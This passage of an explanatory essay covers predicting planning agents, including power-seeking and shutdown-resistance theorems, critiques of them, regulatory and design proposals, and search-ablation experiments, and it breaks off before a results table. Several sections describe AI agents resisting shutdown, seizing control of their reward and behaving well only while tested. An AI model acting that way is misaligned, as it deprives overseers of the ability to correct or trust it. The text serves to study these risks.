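People who work alongside a planner need to know what it will do, but they usually cannot repeat its search. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argues that they can often predict the result better than the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict each turn, but he is confident they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if they had started in another part of the city.

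Yudkowsky doesn't play chess well enough to distinguish a world champion's moves from an ordinary grandmaster's, so he would guess the same move for both in any position. His belief that Garry Kasparov is the stronger player only affects his forecast of who will win.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website that Yudkowsky helped to found, describes knowing what an agent will aim for without being able to predict its exact moves. The term refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose story about a superhumanly intelligent character was rejected by an editor who said that nobody could write it. The entry argues that anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. Its programmers could not do this, because it played better than they did. They still knew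 that it would steer the game toward positions that it rated as good for itself.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer estimates the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to beat her and RandomBlue to play about as badly as her guesses.

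For example, suppose a player has two candidate moves, one obvious and one odd. The observer is sure that the obvious move gives the player a 60% chance of winning. She thinks the odd move has a 90% probability of being a blunder that leaves a 20% chance of winning, and a 10% probability of being brilliant and leaving a 90% chance. Deep Blue can tell which it is and plays the odd move only if it is brilliant, so she assigns a 10% probability to Deep Blue playing it. RandomBlue also plays it 10% of the time, whether or not it is brilliant.

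| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability of the odd move | 10% | 10% |
| Player's chance of winning, before the move | 63% | 57% |
| After the obvious move | 60% | 60% |
| After the odd move | 90% | 27% |

The odd move is bad news for an opponent of Deep Blue, because Deep Blue compared it with the obvious move and rated it higher. RandomBlue's choice gives no information about the move's quality, so the observer keeps her original low opinion of it. The difference would be larger over a full game, since RandomBlue would keep choosing moves at random.

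An observer who can predict a planner's next action exactly may therefore still be unable to predict the result. Arbital attributes this to the observer's limited computing power, since if she could work out every consequence of the odd move, she would already know whether it was brilliant. Good calibration isn't enough to predict the result either. An observer who knows nothing about chess can be perfectly calibrated by giving each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance.

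A reader of Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that a player who picks legal moves at random is also unpredictable move by move, and that this player's defeat is also easy to foresee. Unpredictable moves with a predictable result are therefore not enough to identify a planner. A better sign is that surprising moves tend to turn out well for the player.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* raised the other objection, that a thermostat has the same property. Someone who sets it to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. A thermostat is a reflex agent, so foreseeable results do not require lookahead. They arise whenever a system keeps reducing its distance from a target. Planning extends this to situations in which direct correction fails, as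 when the parcel robot meets the locked door and has to walk away from the office to reach it.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had analysed this way of predicting machines decades earlier. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three stances that a person can take toward a chess computer:

- From the physical stance, the observer applies the laws of nature to the machine's circuits. This would work in principle, but the calculation would be hopelessly long.
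- From the design stance, she follows the instructions of the program and assumes that nothing breaks down.
- From the intentional stance, she attributes goals and information to the machine and works out the most rational move for something with those goals and that information.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent could better predict the computer's moves by asking what a good player would do. The opponent need not believe that the computer has real desires, because the calculation is the same whatever she calls its goals. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies the point to AI safety and recommends that researchers stop debating whether future systems will "be agents".

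Dennett also listed the ways such a forecast can fail. The observer may not know the machine's goals or what information it has. The goals and information may not determine a single best move. Or she may be worse than the machine at finding the best move, which is the case that interests Yudkowsky. She can often still predict the result in that case, even though she can't predict the move. Anyone with a copy of the program can run it to see what it does, but that means repeating the search.

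### What the observer has to know

Yudkowsky's confidence that he will reach the airport depends on his friend wanting him to catch the flight, planning well enough to get there, and knowing the city. Predicting the parcel robot similarly requires a known goal, an adequate search and an accurate model. If all three hold, an observer who knows only that the parcel is for the office can predict that the robot will deliver it, whether the corridor door is open or locked.

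Predicting a planner from its goal fails if the planner does not look far enough ahead, has an inaccurate model of the world, or has a different goal from the one the observer assumes. A robot that plans only three steps ahead stops at a locked door, and so does one that never corrects its outdated map. If the robot pursues a proxy for the intended goal, an observer who assumes the intended goal will confidently predict the wrong result, and improving the robot's search will only make it reach the unintended result more reliably. The prediction also assumes that the agent pursues the same goal each time, which is doubtful for language models whose errors become less consistent as they reason for longer.

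How well a planner can be predicted also depends on which actions it can consider. In tic-tac-toe, people already know the best play, so even a perfect player cannot surprise them. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that this is true only on the board. An agent that could act in the wider world might win by bribing or distracting its opponent. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces. The program searches only legal chess moves. A designer can therefore make a strong planner more predictable by restricting the actions it searches.

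### Steps that many goals share

An observer who does not know a planner's final goal may still be able to predict some of its intermediate steps. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Examples of these intermediate goals include survival, money and other resources, information, and protection of the final goal from tampering. Stuart Russell illustrates survival with a robot that fetches coffee, which it cannot do if it stops working.

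The argument requires lookahead and some knowledge of the wider world. An agent has an incentive to keep its off switch from being used only if its model includes the switch, it predicts that shutdown would make its goal less likely to be achieved, and it chooses actions based on such predictions. A chess program chooses moves by predicting how they affect its chance of winning, but its model does not include the off switch or the effects of shutdown.

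Tarsney (2025) makes the idea precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He describes each situation by the set of lotteries the agent could bring about, where a lottery is a list of final outcomes with their probabilities. He then imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility but whose utilities are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome. If one option keeps open every lottery that another offers and adds more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the set of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

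Survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that stays on can normally get the same result as shutdown by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney also shows that an agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome for a chance at the position with more options.

These results apply to choices where one option includes everything the other offers, but most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can predict a random agent's preference in every such case, so instrumental convergence often gives an observer no basis for prediction. He thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

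### Four outcomes and a theorem

A toy case shows how an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal can make predictions by counting outcomes. The agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and later choose among three other permanent outcomes. The observer treats the values of the four outcomes as independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, so each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The probability that shutdown is best is 1/4, and the probability that one of the alternatives is best is 3/4. With 99 alternatives instead of three, the second probability would be 99%.

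An agent that looks only one step ahead may not see this difference. It compares the reward for one step of being shut down with the reward for one step at the junction. If these too are independent draws from the same distribution, it chooses shutdown half the time. For rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a planner with discount factor γ, the probability that staying on is the better choice is

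P = 1/2 + γ/4.

The formula follows from the average value of staying on. Per step, this value is (1 − γ) times the junction's reward, which averages 1/2, plus γ times the best of the three later rewards, which averages 3/4. The shutdown reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it falls below any number *x* in that range with probability *x*. The probability that staying on is worth more than shutdown is therefore 50% when γ is 0, 62.5% when γ is 0.5 and 72.5% when γ is 0.9. A one-step agent with an accurate value function would make the same choice as the far-sighted agent.

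Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general result of this kind. They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*) is the value of the state under the best policy for a reward function R, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the toy case with uniform rewards, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

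Their theorem covers every way of reassigning any reward function's rewards among the states, so it does not depend on random draws. If the four outcomes are worth 10, 5, 2 and 1, there are 24 assignments, of which six put the 10 on shutdown and 18 put it elsewhere. The proof swaps the rewards of shutdown and another outcome. This turns every assignment in which shutdown is best into one in which the other outcome is best, so shutdown can never be best in a majority of assignments.

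More generally, Turner and colleagues compare two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. If the first action's set contains a copy of the second's, then at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. This holds for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. In one example, a Pac-Man player who moves left runs into a ghost and ends the game, while other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's real scoring.

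Moving to a state with more power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The second route is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour for most reward functions.

How much an agent would give up to avoid shutdown also depends on its horizon. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an agent that earns a reward *r* per step and faces a probability *p* of shutdown at each step. It can remove this risk permanently by paying a cost C and losing one step's reward. Doing so increases its expected reward if

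C < γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

With a 1% risk per step and γ at 0.99, the agent would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to resist. If γ is below about 0.91, which corresponds to a horizon of 11 steps, it would not resist even when C is zero. This effect of the horizon is one reason to consider training agents with a short one. However, the model is very simple. It assumes that resistance always succeeds, and the agent gives no weight to what people want unless the designer builds that into C.

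### Does coherence imply a goal?

The theorem applies to agents that maximize a reward. A traditional argument for expecting capable AI systems to do this is that an agent whose choices do not maximize any expected utility will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Training and competition would then weed out such agents.

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the power-seeking theorem, rejected this inference in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes the function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all others. Coherence alone therefore does not show that an agent cares about outcomes, let alone that it will resist being switched off.

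The researcher Katja Grace replied in 2021 that coherence arguments still describe a pressure toward goal-directed behaviour. An agent with inconsistent preferences about outcomes could do better by its own standards if it made them consistent. This makes goal-directed behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Tarsney assumes that his agents maximize expected utility, but he too doubts that coherence arguments can justify this assumption.

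Shah's objection has little force against an agent built to compare predicted outcomes with a goal. It matters for systems built in other ways, such as networks trained to imitate text, because users cannot infer from good performance alone that these systems have become planners.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their theorem does not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. Turner has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, he has also argued that trained policies do not optimize reward. Rewards in training strengthen some of a network's tendencies and weaken others, so the finished policy may pursue something that was correlated with reward in training, or nothing in particular.

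In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replace the assumption of optimality with the weaker assumption that the decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter, such as the goal, redirects it to different outcomes. In the toy case, any rule that chooses among the four outcomes only by their values ends in shutdown with probability 1/4. This holds whether the agent seeks the best outcome, seeks the worst, or picks at random among those above some threshold.

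The result is broader than the original theorem but depends on the same symmetry. If training ties the agent's choice to a particular outcome, for example by rewarding it for shutting down whenever asked, counting outcomes no longer gives the probability.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training in the argument. They assume that training determines how an agent behaves in the states it has visited, and that every reward function compatible with this behaviour is equally likely. The agent then reaches a new state where it can shut down or continue. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives an equally likely reward function, which favours continuing if the discount factor γ is high enough. When there are many states the agent can keep returning to, shutdown becomes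 unlikely.

The weak point is the assumption that the reward functions are equally likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares it to supposing that a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is as likely as not to steal an albino snake, having never seen one. Trained networks apply what they have learned to new situations, so training makes some reward functions much more likely than others. Thorstad grants that they do this imperfectly. Experiments, rather than a count of reward functions, are needed to find out whether a particular agent does it well enough.

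### Thorstad's case against the counting argument

In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would improve an agent's chances of achieving a goal from the claim that the agent would pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

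Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states. In his example, the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 97 permanent outcomes and the rest of the world contains three, the method used in the toy case gives a 97% probability that the best outcome is in Dreamland. The reasoning that led to the prediction of resistance to shutdown would now imply that most agents choose to enter Dreamland. A defender of the theorem can reply that any sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally. Thorstad agrees, but he points out that this reply means no longer treating every reassignment of values alike.

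Tarsney's argument from included options partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on counting states. If an agent that stays on can still reach whatever outcome shutdown would bring, staying on is at least as good as shutting down, whatever utilities the agent assigns to final outcomes. The argument holds only if the agent can in fact reach the same outcome later and cares only about the outcome, not about, for example, whether it obeyed an instruction.

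Thorstad adds that language models understand human instructions too well to pursue a goal such as curing cancer by infecting everybody with tumours. He described that plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical does not show how it would act with real tools. His stronger point is that Turner and colleagues' model leaves out training, which strongly influences an agent's values.

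*Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes a similar criticism of a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley's agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Given six assumptions about its preferences, the agent will try to prevent a press whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. One assumption is that the agent has no preference about interfering with the button apart from the consequences.

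Thorstad objects that the model leaves out the request to shut down. A request is evidence that something is wrong, so it can change what the agent expects. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10, shutdown at 4 and a catastrophe at −100. If a request convinces it that staying on carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the expected value of staying on falls to −1, and the agent shuts down. If the request convinces it of only a 2% risk, the expected value is 7.8, and it resists. An agent that respects human wishes for their own sake also violates Thornley's assumption about the button.

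This reply works only if the agent takes people's warnings seriously and already considers the catastrophe bad. Thorstad thinks that reasonably trained agents will meet both conditions, and that those who expect otherwise bear the burden of proof. Thornley and others want designs that stay safe even if the conditions aren't met. They propose, for example, training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives, but Thorstad thinks this would hurt the agents' performance.

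### Three proposals for design

Researchers who accept that a planner will competently pursue its objective still disagree about whether to build one. Yann LeCun regards explicit objectives as the way to make AI controllable. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, written in 2022 when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he proposes a system that uses a learned world model to predict the results of possible action sequences and chooses the sequence with the lowest cost. Part of the cost is built in, and training cannot change it. In later talks he calls the approach "objective-driven AI" and adds guardrails, which are extra cost terms that every plan must satisfy. On this view, a language model is harder to control because it produces its answer word by word without checking the result against a stated objective.

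LeCun has also dismissed the coffee-fetching argument, arguing that anyone able to build such a machine would add safeguards to its objective. He still held this position in August 2025, when he named submission to humans and empathy as two guardrails that designers should build in. Later that year he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company developing systems that plan with world models.

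In the toy case, a guardrail could be a large penalty on staying on after a request to shut down. This would make shutdown the best outcome, whatever values the outcomes otherwise had. But the planner applies the penalty to predicted states, so the penalty works only if the world model correctly predicts when a plan would break the rule. The penalty also has to cover every way of breaking it. *Advanced agent properties* warns that if designers rule out one harmful strategy, a more powerful search will tend to find the nearest one they did not rule out.

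Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell reached the opposite conclusion in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024. They discuss long-term planning agents, which prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long period. If such an agent maximizes reward and people can withhold that reward, it has an incentive to take control of it from them. Testing may not reveal the danger, because a capable agent could recognize the test and behave well until it ended. They therefore propose that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this type and should control the resources needed to build them.

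LeCun's proposal depends on designers being able to write an adequate objective and check that the system follows it. Cohen and his co-authors doubt that anyone could safely run that check on a sufficiently capable system. Their argument is strongest for agents that maximize a reward signal over a long horizon. It is less clear how it applies to a language model trained mostly on text and then adapted to long tasks, because such a model may plan without maximizing any single quantity.

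In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors proposed an alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system could help with research and serve as a guardrail for other systems, estimating how likely a proposed action was to cause harm and blocking it if the risk was too high. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

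A Scientist AI would still need a good model, perhaps a better one than a planner needs, because people would rely on its probabilities directly. Unlike a planner, it would not choose actions by their predicted results. But a user could easily remove this difference by asking which of a thousand possible actions is most likely to achieve some goal, taking that action, reporting what happened and asking again. Together, the user and the predictor would form a goal-based agent, so the safety of the proposal depends partly on who has access to the system and what they connect it to.

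## Experiments that switch lookahead on and off

The arguments about planners are based on the assumption that lookahead makes an agent more capable. Researchers can measure its contribution with an ablation, which means removing the search from a working agent and seeing how much worse it performs. They can also add a search to an agent that lacks one. The results depend heavily on whether the search runs while the agent is learning or only when it acts.

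### How MuZero works

The founding ablation is by Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and video games using a model that it learns from experience. The model has three parts:

- An encoder turns the agent's recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
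- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value.

Training only requires a hidden state to support good predictions of rewards, values and the search's choices, so the state doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen.

Before each move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search on this model, with a fixed number of simulations. Its selection rule differs from the one described earlier because it uses the policy. At the search budgets in these experiments, it picks the action with the highest value of approximately

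Q + 1.25 · π · √N / (1 + n),

where π is the probability that the policy gives the action. As in the earlier rule, Q is the action's average result (here on a scale from 0 to 1), n is its number of trials and N is the total. Suppose that after 100 trials one action has a policy probability of 50%, 60 trials and an average of 0.55. Another has a probability of 2%, one trial and a result of 0.5. Their scores are about 0.65 and 0.63, so the search stays with the first. The earlier rule, which ignores the policy, would score them at 0.83 and 2.65 and switch to the second. MuZero's search therefore spends little effort on actions that its policy considers unlikely.

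When the simulations run out, MuZero chooses each action with a probability based on how often the search tried it. It also stores these counts and trains its policy to match their proportions. If the policy gave an action 10% and the search spent 30 of its 50 simulations on it, training pushes the policy toward 60%. The improved policy then guides the next search, and it can also act without any search.

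### Removing the search from MuZero

MuZero uses search to produce training targets for the policy, to choose actions during training, which determines what experience the agent collects, and to choose actions when the finished agent is tested. Hamrick and colleagues built versions of MuZero that used search for only some of these purposes and trained them on eight tasks. Three involved controlling simulated bodies, three were video games, and the other two were Go on a small board and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

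They scored each version on a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is the full MuZero. The most limited version looked only one step ahead to compute its learning targets and acted directly from its policy. Its median score was 46.7. The other versions scored as follows, with the tasks that depended most on search at test time listed first:

| Task | Search for learning targets only | Search for collecting experience only | Search for both, none when tested |
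|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Go, 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (stand up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah (run) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

The agents in the last column are reflex agents when tested. They still reach a median of 90.3% of the full agent's score, so most of the benefit of planning in these tasks comes from how search shapes the policy during training.

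Without search at test time, the agent's performance drops much more than the median in two environments. Its win rate in Go against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, falls from 72% to 40%, and it loses two thirds of its score on Acrobot. In Sokoban, the share of puzzles it fails to solve rises from 3% to 15%, although the loss looks small on the normalized scale.

Some of the failures in the table come more from the model than from the search. On Acrobot, the agent that used search only to compute learning targets earned almost no reward. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained its model to reconstruct the agent's observations, it did earn reward. On four other tasks, the same change made agents learn faster on all but Humanoid, but the contributions of search stayed much the same.

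Training with search trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees did better there. In Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man game with changing mazes, deeper trees made the policy worse. The number of simulations mattered more than the depth, and two simulations per move were enough to learn Ms. Pacman well. On many tasks, performance rose with the number of simulations and then fell.

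*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) examines when thorough planning helps by comparing a light planner, which improves an existing policy by one step, with a thorough one, which finds the best policy in the model. Inside the model, the thorough planner's policy is always at least as good. It is also at least as good in the real world if the two policies rank in the same order there, even if the model is wrong about many other things. If the order is reversed, the light planner does as well or better.

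Alver and Precup also found that background planning did better than decision-time planning with older, simpler algorithms, but that modern decision-time planners could match or beat it. They attribute this partly to the modern planners updating their value estimates only from real experience, and partly to their ability to improve on the stored policy at test time. This fits the results on Acrobot and Go. It is also consistent with the high scores of MuZero's policy on the other tasks, because that policy had learned from decision-time searches.

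### Giving a finished agent more search

In a separate evaluation that excluded Go, Hamrick and colleagues varied only how much the trained agents searched. The normal budget of 10 to 50 simulations, depending on the task, added 7.4 percentage points over no search. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal budget. More search improved performance on Acrobot and Sokoban, worsened it on Minipacman, and had no clear effect on the other tasks.

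The decline could come from model errors that build up along imagined paths, as in the theory of harmful depth. To test this, the researchers replaced the learned model with the real simulator of each task. More search then helped on every task except Hero, so model errors had been part of the problem. But the median gain over the normal agent was only about two points with 25, 125 or 625 simulations. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but with the simulator the agent could tell when the ghosts would stop being edible, which it normally couldn't know.

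When Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, performance collapsed, even when the agent planned with a perfect model, the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions per state, so a budget of five simulations lets breadth-first search try each action once and choose the one with the highest estimated value. The agent did much worse this way than when it followed its policy without search.

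The collapse occurs because the value function trains on states that the agent visits, and the agent rarely takes actions that its policy considers bad. The value estimates for the results of those actions are therefore unreliable, and some are far too high. Breadth-first search examines all actions equally and picks the one with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. MuZero's usual search avoids most of these errors because the policy steers it toward familiar actions. The collapse is thus evidence of a mismatch between the search and the value function rather than a general weakness of breadth-first search, which works well when it checks for real goals instead of using learned values.

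Another protection is to reject predictions that can't come true. Some planners use a learned generator to propose future states to aim for. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that most such planners accept these targets even when they are unreachable. Adding a component that learned to identify and discard unreachable targets significantly improved several kinds of planner.

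Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search helps in unfamiliar mazes. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones, some generated in the same way and some in a different style. When search used the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then fell sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But their scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes, and fell again at 3,125 simulations.

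Search did not make up for a policy and value function that failed to generalize. Hamrick and colleagues point out that if both do generalize, it is unclear how much the model adds. The test changed the mazes but not the rules or rewards, so it gives little evidence about altered rewards, where a planner has a different kind of advantage. The researchers also concede that popular benchmarks may require little planning. Search at test time substantially improved performance only in Acrobot and Go.

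### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test of how much a policy can learn, because search has dominated computer chess since the 1950s. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from Lichess for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* and used the chess program Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move and produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one machine about 24 years.

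They then trained neural networks to predict these estimates from the position and the move. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, plays by estimating the chance of winning for each legal move and choosing the move with the highest estimate, without working out the resulting position or any reply. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required the complete sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it could not have solved most of the puzzles by memorizing the answers.

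In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was 2299. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) consider "grandmaster" too strong a label. Ratings from different groups of players are not comparable, online ratings run higher than in-person tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines another searchless network, which won all five games against the study's only opponent, a person rated above 2100.

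Ratings from a single tournament allow a fairer comparison. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. AlphaZero is DeepMind's predecessor to MuZero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same principles.

| Program | Policy alone | Value network alone | Tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
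| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

On this scale, a player rated 400 points higher can expect to score about 91%. Leela with search is rated 566 points above its policy alone, so it should score about 96% against it. Most of that gap remains when the program compares moves using the value network, which amounts to looking one move ahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes that even depth-one search beat policies that choose a move directly, and tries to close the gap by training the policy to look ahead.

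The 270-million-parameter network also scored 412 points below the Stockfish setting that supplied its training data. It had learned much, but not all, of what the search found.

Searchless play has improved since then. Leela's networks learn from search as MuZero's do. The policy trains on how often the search tried each move, and the value network trains on who won the game (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a new network on such games. Its design treats each square of the board as a separate input. When it chose moves directly, it scored 2374 on a scale where the network of Ruoss and colleagues is set at 2299, while using about 1/56 as much computation per move. When it instead compared the positions after each legal move, it scored 2466.

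Search remained useful with the better network. Monroe and colleagues also put the network into the full Leela program, where it added more than 100 points over the previous network at each of three time limits. With the new design, Leela beat Stockfish to win three online computer tournaments. A stronger policy and value function improve play with or without search, and the best programs combine a strong network with search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026. These ratings come from a different pool of opponents, so they can't be compared with the figures above.

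Copying a search is also not quite the right training for an agent that will play without one. Miłosz and colleagues identify two mismatches. First, the move the search examined most is an imperfect guide to the best move for a player who cannot search; it may, for example, need a precise follow-up that only a search would find. Second, the training games come from a stronger player and contain different positions from those the searchless player will reach.

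They therefore gave Leela's released network about 2,000 more training steps on games it played against itself without search. Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on mate-in-four problems rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A comparison network trained only on puzzles improved most on them, but its rating fell by about 260 points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor measure of how much of a search a policy has absorbed.

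In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the right move was its second choice, so a search limited to the few most promising moves would often have included the solution. This helps explain why policies that play well alone still gain so much from search, which can correct errors the policy makes in a single pass by checking a few plausible moves.

### Errors that more search does not remove

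The experiments so far measure average performance and give little evidence about how an agent fares against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), using KataGo, an open-source Go program that combines a neural network with tree search and plays far better than any person. They trained an attacking program that could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The attacker learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play Go well.

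Their first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. KataGo passed before it had secured its territory, and the attacker then passed and won on points under the scoring rules that computer programs use. The attack won more than 99% of games when KataGo did not search, and just over half when KataGo searched enough to play at a nearly superhuman level.

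Extra search was much less effective against a later attack. The attacker lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring around a smaller group, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

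The two attacks differ in how far ahead a search must look to expose the mistake. After a premature pass, the loss is one move away and the score is exact, so the search only has to examine the attacker's reply. The capture of the ring may be dozens of moves away. Until then, the value function makes the same error in almost every position searched, so averaging more evaluations does not correct it, and only a search that reaches the capture itself does. In chess, similar errors in neighbouring positions help protect programs from the pathology of deeper search, but in this attack they keep deeper search from correcting the evaluation.

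Further training might fix the value function if search can't. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on positions with rings. For the second, the researchers repeatedly trained an attacker and then a defender against it. The third used a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture.

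Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, winning 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the reliable attacks were again variations on the ring. The third network had a different architecture and still lost, so the weakness is unlikely to come from one particular design. The result shows that a program can search extensively and play at a superhuman level on average, yet still fail in ways that a deliberate opponent can cause repeatedly. It does not show that every planner has such a flaw, since the attackers trained specifically against a fixed opponent, which an ordinary human player can't do.

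### Simulators for language-model agents

Language-model agents usually choose each action directly from what they have read so far. In ReAct, a common method, the model writes a short line of reasoning and then an action. Researchers have added lookahead by giving the agent a text simulator, often another language model, that predicts what the agent would see after an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this work, notes that these agents face the usual trade-off between search depth and computation.

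In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested lookahead in WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent receives a request for an item, such as a blue short-sleeved shirt in medium for under $50, and has to search, choose the options and buy the right item. At each step of the lookahead version, the language model lists the five most promising actions, a simulator predicts the page each would lead to, and the language model picks the action with the best predicted result. This takes seven model calls per step instead of one.

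On 200 tasks, the results were:

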